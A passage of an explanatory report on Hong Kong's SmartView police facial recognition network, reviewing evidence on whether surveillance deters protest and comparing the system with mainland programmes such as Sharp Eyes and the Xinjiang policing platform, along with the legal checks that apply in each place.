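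Glukhin argued that police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him through the metro's cameras. The Russian government did not explicitly deny this. Glukhin could not prove it because Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology or tell him about it. The judges accepted his account, partly because nothing else explained how police had identified him so quickly.

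In *Glukhin v Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. The court called facial recognition highly intrusive, especially in live use, and wrote that using it against peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on speech and assembly. Because Glukhin had endangered nobody, the court found no pressing social need to use the technology against him.

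Moscow's police were enforcing a law when they looked for Glukhin, so a promise to search only for suspected offenders would not have protected him. It would not protect a Hong Kong resident at a peaceful but unauthorised march either. Hong Kong's courts do not have to follow the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in his case, though they often consult European decisions on similarly worded rights. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime depends on modern technology, and they did not ban police facial recognition or measure how many people it deters.

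### What studies have measured

Researchers have several ways to estimate how much facial recognition deters protest, and each has a weakness. The simplest is to survey people. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises the city's mayor, surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners for a 2019 report on live facial recognition. Of those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where police used it, although a majority of all respondents found police use acceptable. People do not always act as they tell pollsters they will, and the findings may not apply to Hong Kong because London's police were not arresting people for holding flowers.

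In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 American internet users, chosen at random, that the government might monitor what they do online. All 255 then read a made-up Facebook post about air strikes and said how willing they would be to comment. The reminder made people who thought surveillance was justified less willing to voice an opinion they believed was unpopular. The study measured online comments, and people give up less by not commenting than by staying away from a march they care about.

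Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months, before and after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies in June 2013. Views had been rising, then fell by about 20% to 30%, depending on the measure. Reading an encyclopaedia is lawful, so the drop is close to what the chilling-effect argument predicts. But news coverage also changed that summer, and lost interest may explain part of the drop.

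The most relevant large study, *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023), compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in mainland China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

Finding out whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder, because officials buy the most where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside officials' control. Weather that makes protest more likely led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in areas that had bought little.

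This suggests that the technology helps suppress protest, but does not show how. People may have stayed at home out of fear, or police may already have detained the organisers, and only the first is a chilling effect. Areas that bought more facial recognition may have tightened control in other ways at the same time, although the researchers tested other explanations, such as differences in wealth. News reports of unrest also include riots as well as peaceful gatherings, and deterring riots is not a harm.

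An experiment in Hong Kong complicates the last step of the argument. Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to join the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. They told a random group of them how many of their fellow students planned to go. Students became less likely to go if they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely if they learned it would be lower. So when cameras keep some people away, others might feel more needed. But the 2016 march was lawful and fairly safe, and a small crowd is more frightening when police may arrest the people in it.

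### Protest before the cameras

A serious problem for the chilling-effect argument is that street protest in Hong Kong had nearly vanished before November 2026, after pandemic limits on gatherings, the national security laws and the closure of the groups that used to organise marches. According to a February 2026 Human Rights Watch count cited by CIVICUS, authorities had arrested at least 365 people for alleged national security offences since 2020 and convicted 174. If hardly anyone marches, cameras cannot reduce turnout much, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the laws.

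In an interview about the camera plan, security secretary Chris Tang gave a different explanation for why there are few protests. He said that authorities had not rejected any protest applications since 2022 and that residents had many other channels for expressing opinions, according to The Standard's *Police CCTV cameras to have facial recognition says security chief*. Tang is right that the number of protests is a crude measure of freedom, but a count of refusals leaves out people who never apply or who give up. In March 2023, for example, the Hong Kong Women Workers' Association cancelled a police-approved march the day before it was due.

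Later that month, about 80 people marched against a land reclamation plan in the Tseung Kwan O district. Police made them wear numbered tags around their necks. They marched even though police could identify each of them, so the risk of identification does not deter everyone. Their cause, however, was local and fairly safe, unlike the Prince Edward commemoration.

Whether cameras deter someone from protesting depends on how much risk the person already sees. Suppose a woman will leave flowers at Prince Edward only if she thinks her chance of arrest is below 2%. Cameras that raise her estimate from 1% to 3% would keep her at home, but if her estimate was already 5%, she would have stayed home without them. Harsh penalties lower the risk that people will accept, so they can make cameras a stronger deterrent for some while leaving fewer people for the cameras to deter.

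There may be almost nobody left for the cameras to deter from political rallies. They are more likely to deter people who still do small things because they expect to go unnoticed, such as leaving flowers at a quiet hour, attending an activist's trial or visiting an independent bookshop. This deterrence would not appear in police statistics on marches.

Researchers could test whether SmartView deters protest as it expands by surveying residents before and after cameras reach their district, and comparing the answers with those from districts where police have not yet installed any. To protect people who are afraid to answer, they could give everyone a list of harmless activities, add a sensitive one to half the lists, and ask only how many items each person had done. The difference between the two averages would estimate the share of people who had done the sensitive activity, without anyone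 having to admit it.

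## Comparison with mainland China

Many of the protesters who attacked smart lampposts in 2019 feared that Hong Kong's cameras would come to work like the mainland's. The activist Joshua Wong said then that the government could not promise to keep facial recognition out of the lampposts "because of the pressure from Beijing" (Yeung, *Hong Kong plans to install thousands of surveillance cameras*, CNN, 2024). Since then, some people have compared SmartView's equipment with the mainland's, and others have compared the political systems that control that equipment.

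### Who makes the comparison

Commenting on the 2024 camera plan, Samantha Hoffman, a researcher at the National Bureau of Asian Research who specialises in how the Chinese state uses technology, told CNN that Hong Kong's use of cameras and facial recognition would probably "begin to look a lot like those in mainland China over time". Steve Tsang warned of political repression and said the same plan would probably bring Hong Kong's policing closer to the mainland's unless the authorities ruled out using the cameras for repression.

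Normann Witzleb was more cautious. He told CNN that Hong Kong law differs from mainland law in some respects, and asked whether police would search live or recorded video, who could authorise a search, for what purposes, and which collections of photographs police would use. By November 2026 the police had answered all but the last question.

In a dispatch of 3 October 2025, published in the Jamaica Observer, AFP itself described the plan as bringing Hong Kong "closer to China", where authorities often monitor public spaces with advanced technology. Eric Lai's comments in the same dispatch do not mention the mainland. On the day of the activation, AFP made no direct comparison, but its report as published by Noovo Info also mentioned Beijing's tighter control of the city and China's use of AI surveillance.

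Nieuws.nl's Dutch version, *Hongkong voert AI-gezichtsherkenning in op straat* (2026), went further and reported "broad criticism" of the activation. The article, which credits AFP and the Dutch agency ANP, said several unnamed organisations were extremely critical and mentioned warnings of automated censorship and pre-emptive suppression of dissent.

Those warnings were probably about China. Street cameras do not censor anything, and in the French text the organisations are worried about AI surveillance in China. A Dutch editor may have shortened a sentence about China so that it seemed to be about Hong Kong. The Dutch article also credits AI with nearly 3,000 arrests that police attribute to the camera network as a whole, and it is poor evidence that any organisation criticised SmartView.

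None of these reports quotes a named person comparing the activated system with the mainland's. In October 2026, the mainland news site Guancha wrote that Hong Kong's surveillance was spreading from public facilities into private malls and moving from recorded footage towards live identification. It cautioned that the city did not yet have a real-time face-tracking network.

### Sharp Eye and Sharp Eyes

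Some English reports give SmartView almost the same name as a mainland programme. SmartView's Chinese name is 銳眼, literally "sharp eye", and a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Hong Kong Police Expand AI Surveillance with Facial and License Plate Recognition* calls it the "Sharp Eye" system.

The Chinese name of the mainland's Sharp Eyes programme is 雪亮工程 (*Xueliang Gongcheng*), roughly "Bright as Snow Project". It comes from a Mao Zedong saying about the sharp eyes of the masses, which, according to ChinaFile, celebrated people who spied on one another. The Chinese names of SmartView and Sharp Eyes share no characters, so their similar English names are not evidence of a connection.

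### What Skynet and Sharp Eyes collect

Skynet (天网) began in 2005 as a camera programme for public areas in cities. Liyanage (2024), in *Tyranny of City Brain*, cites a 2017 article in the mainland magazine People's Weekly that described Skynet as 20 million cameras that could detect and recognise vehicles and pedestrians. The article compared the cameras to "sleepless police officers" who remember passing faces.

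Nine government bodies launched Sharp Eyes in 2015 to extend this surveillance into the countryside. According to ChinaFile, the government wanted cameras to cover all "key public spaces", and officials warned in documents that people from different places could band together and assemble illegally. The programme's stated purposes therefore included controlling gatherings as well as fighting crime.

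The mainland's Sharp Eyes programme combines public and private cameras with other data. *How China harnesses data fusion to make sense of surveillance data*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes platforms that match faces and vehicles against many video sources and add their locations. The programme also aims to collect phone numbers, WeChat accounts and device hardware addresses. In Linyi, where officials tested the programme, residents could watch camera feeds on their televisions and report crimes with the remote control.

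Another national system, Police Cloud, combines identity cards, medical histories, hotel stays, supermarket memberships and records of people who petitioned the government. Police use such systems to watch "focus personnel", a category that includes petitioners and people accused of undermining social stability. Hoffman told CNN that mainland systems tend to track listed people across a city, perhaps because those people have a history of mental illness or have joined protests.

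CNN also cited a New York Times finding that mainland police used facial recognition, among other tools, to track down people who protested against Covid restrictions in late 2022. This is the closest mainland parallel to what SmartView's critics fear. But CSET cautions that mainland departments often hold incomplete data in incompatible systems and fail to share it, so they cannot easily follow everyone.

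### The Xinjiang policing platform

The worst documented harm is in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system there. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app officials used with the platform and asked Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it.

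Officials used the app to record details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour, and linked them to the person's identity card number. The platform also received data from checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and street cameras, some of which had facial recognition.

Much of the flagging appeared to follow simple rules. If someone used more electricity than normal, drove a car registered to another person or left their home area without permission, the platform flagged them for officials to investigate. The app classed 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious and listed 36 types of people for officials to watch.

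Human Rights Watch reported that authorities detained some of the people the platform flagged and sent them to political education camps. It cited credible estimates that the camps held as many as a million people. Detainees had no right to a lawyer, and some suffered torture. Chinese officials said the camps were vocational training centres that prevented terrorism, and announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated.

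Human Rights Watch examined the app but not the central system, so it could not count how many detentions began with an automatic flag. Facial recognition was a small part of the app, used to check faces against identity photographs. The harm depended on broad rules about who was suspicious and on officials' power to detain people without trial. A city could therefore install the same cameras without causing the same harm, and much simpler software could cause similar harm.

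### Cameras per resident

HKFP's *Hong Kong to install 2000 more CCTV cameras in 2024* (2024) cites Comparitech, a technology research firm, which counted 439 cameras per 1,000 people in mainland cities and seven per 1,000 in Hong Kong.

The mainland figure is a poor measure of police surveillance because it almost certainly includes cameras in shops and offices that police cannot watch remotely. Comparitech divided an estimate of all the cameras in China, more than 600 million, by the country's population. The other rates in the table are based on counts of cameras in government networks and approximate populations.

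| Network or count | Cameras | Per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| SmartView, end of 2025 | 11,000 | 1.5 |
| SmartView, planned for 2028 | 60,000 | 8 |
| Beijing video-sharing platform, planned in 2019 | 200,000, possibly rising to 1 million | 9, possibly rising to 46 |
| Skynet, as described in 2017 | 20 million | 14 |
| Singapore, figure Chris Tang gave in 2024 | 90,000 | 15 |
| All cameras in mainland China, Comparitech 2023 | More than 600 million | 439 |

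By 2028, SmartView would have almost as many cameras per resident as Beijing's platform was initially designed to have. The mainland figures are old, and mainland networks have probably grown since, but Hong Kong's planned network is still much closer in scale to a mainland police network than the Comparitech figures suggest.

### Where the systems differ

| Point | SmartView | Mainland systems |
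|---|---|---|
| Matching | An inspector approves each use, which may then run continuously on chosen cameras | Platforms match faces across many sources; the share of cameras doing so live is unclear |
| Identity records | Police have announced no link to identity card photographs | Police link data to national identity numbers |
| Travel records | Police have connected airport and railway cameras but announced no link to tickets or border records | Police Cloud includes hotel stays; the Xinjiang platform tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles |
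| Ethnicity | Unknown whether the software can sort faces by ethnicity; no reported profiling | Police single out Uyghurs for closer surveillance |
| Supplier | Not disclosed | Yitu, Huawei and Hikvision in one Fujian project; a state military contractor's subsidiary in Xinjiang |
| Sharing with mainland agencies | Unknown | Departments share data, but unevenly |

The biggest known difference is that the Xinjiang platform combined video with details of people's phones, homes, relatives and religion, while SmartView, as the police describe it, searches video for faces and number plates. Hong Kong's government could build a broader system because it already holds identity card photographs and requires people to register SIM cards in their own names, but there is no evidence that it has done so.

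Internal approval is a weaker distinction than it seems, since officials in Xinjiang also needed a superior's approval to open a person's full profile. The requirement did not protect people there, because the superiors were carrying out the same campaign. The inspector's approval in Hong Kong will likewise protect people only from searches that the force considers wrong.

Claims of ethnic profiling need separate evidence. Human Rights Watch found that most of the behaviour the Xinjiang app treated as suspicious had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion, although the campaign it served targeted Turkic Muslims. In the central city of Sanmenxia, the software itself checked for ethnicity. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that police there had screened faces 500,000 times in a month to see whether they belonged to Uyghurs. No report describes SmartView being used to identify people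 by ethnicity.

### The supplier and access from the mainland

星島日報 reported before the activation that Police Commissioner Joe Chow had refused to publish technical details. His refusal makes it harder to find out whose software SmartView uses. Police cited geopolitical risk when they proposed hiring a supplier directly. They may have meant that sanctions could cut off a foreign supplier, a concern that would favour a mainland company, but the phrase could also mean other things.

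It would be more useful to know whether the supplier's engineers can connect to SmartView remotely and see its data than to know the supplier's nationality. Nationality would not show how police use the system, since mainland surveillance itself relies heavily on equipment from American companies such as Intel and Nvidia, according to CSET.

Hong Kong police have not said in the statements reported so far whether mainland agencies can receive facial recognition data. Article 53 of the 2020 national security law requires Beijing's national security office in Hong Kong to set up ways of sharing information with the city's national security authorities. Under Article 60, Hong Kong has no jurisdiction over what the office's staff do in the course of their duties under the law. If SmartView data reached that office, neither the Privacy Commissioner nor a Hong Kong court could readily find out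 what happened to it.

General data protection law offers little extra protection. Section 33 of the Privacy Ordinance would restrict transfers of personal data out of the city, but the government had still not brought it into force three decades after lawmakers passed it. The limits on using data for a new purpose do apply, but have exemptions for crime and security.

None of this shows that any data has crossed the border. Even the Xinjiang platform seemed poorly connected to the rest of the country. Its app let officials record that a missing person had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch thought this would have been unnecessary if the platform were connected to similar systems elsewhere. The police could reduce the uncertainty by saying whether any agency outside Hong Kong can search SmartView or request its results.

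### Courts and regulators

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2019 that China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, answers only to the Communist Party and need not report its surveillance to any other government agency. Mainland courts sometimes restrain companies. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a safari park to delete a visitor's facial data, but suing a business is very different from challenging the police over a political case.

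Hong Kong still has a privacy regulator that is separate from the police, and its courts can still rule against the government. In 2024 the High Court acquitted two of the 16 democrats who contested subversion charges over an unofficial primary, though it convicted the other 14. But Beijing can override the city's courts by interpreting the national security law, as it did in December 2022 after they allowed the publisher Jimmy Lai to hire a British barrister. Hong Kong's police therefore face more outside checks than mainland police, but those checks are weakest in national security cases.

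### Whether mainland rules require clearer signs

In 2025 the mainland introduced two sets of rules relevant to systems like SmartView. The State Council's *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025) took effect on 1 April and cover cameras in streets, stations and commercial centres. The internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security issued separate measures on facial recognition in March, which took effect on 1 June, according to Hunton's *China releases new rules regarding the use of facial recognition technology*.

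Mainland China's rules on camera signs are stricter than Hong Kong's. Article 13 of the mainland's video regulations requires whoever manages a camera system, including mall owners, to put up a prominent sign. In Hong Kong, police leave it up to mall owners whether to post SmartView notices beside their cameras.

The mainland rules have less of an advantage on the content of the signs. Article 13 does not require a sign to mention that police may obtain the footage, so a mainland mall could apparently comply with an ordinary camera sign. Hong Kong police say the city's malls already have such signs. If a mainland manager puts up no sign, police can order a correction, but the regulations set no fine for that breach alone.

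The facial recognition measures also require prominent signs beside facial recognition equipment in public places. They are less clear about ordinary mall cameras that send video to police computers for facial recognition. The mainland's personal information law lets state bodies withhold notice when giving it would hinder their duties. The mainland rules are clearer than Hong Kong's about the duty to put up a sign, but they do not guarantee that visitors learn when a camera is connected to police systems.

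Other parts of the regulations give people less protection than Hong Kong's arrangements. Mainland operators must keep footage for at least 30 days, whereas Hong Kong police promise to keep it for no more than 31 days unless the public interest requires longer. Mainland malls must also register their cameras with the police, while a Hong Kong mall can decline to join SmartView. Beijing's police set a deadline of 1 July 2025 for registering existing systems.

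The regulations also require operators to record who retrieves footage and why, and require the police to supervise their own officers. Hong Kong's police describe similar internal controls. Such rules can discourage careless or corrupt searches, but on the mainland they leave the police to judge their own conduct.

### The reply that many places use the technology

Hong Kong officials answer the comparison by pointing to other countries. Tang told the newspaper Sing Tao Daily in June 2024 that Singapore had 90,000 cameras and Britain more than seven million, according to Yeung. In February 2026 Chow said many places around the world already used facial recognition, RTHK reported.

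Chow was right, and the point answers AFP's sentence about advanced technology well. London's police also scan faces in the street, and Singapore had more cameras per resident in 2024 than Hong Kong plans for 2028. But Tang's figure of seven million cameras in Britain has the same flaw as Comparitech's figure for the mainland, because most of the British cameras belong to businesses and households and are not connected to one police system.

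The reply is a much weaker answer to Hoffman, who told CNN that "the difference is how the technology is being used". Hoffman accepted that Britain and the United States might also have problems with surveillance, but argued that China's party-state uses the law to keep itself in power.

Even with identical software, a rule that police may search only for suspected criminals would permit different searches in London and Hong Kong, because the two places have different laws on political speech. If someone shouted a slogan accusing the police of killing protesters, London officers would normally have no crime to investigate, but Hong Kong officers might suspect sedition and search for the speaker's face.

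Events have supported part of Hoffman's prediction. Hong Kong has since activated facial recognition and started bringing private malls into the network, as Sharp Eyes did with private cameras. A standing watch list of petitioners or former protesters would be a much clearer step towards the mainland model. Such a list would break the police's promise to use facial recognition only for crimes and high-risk missing people, but the public could not easily discover it because there is no known outside reviewer.
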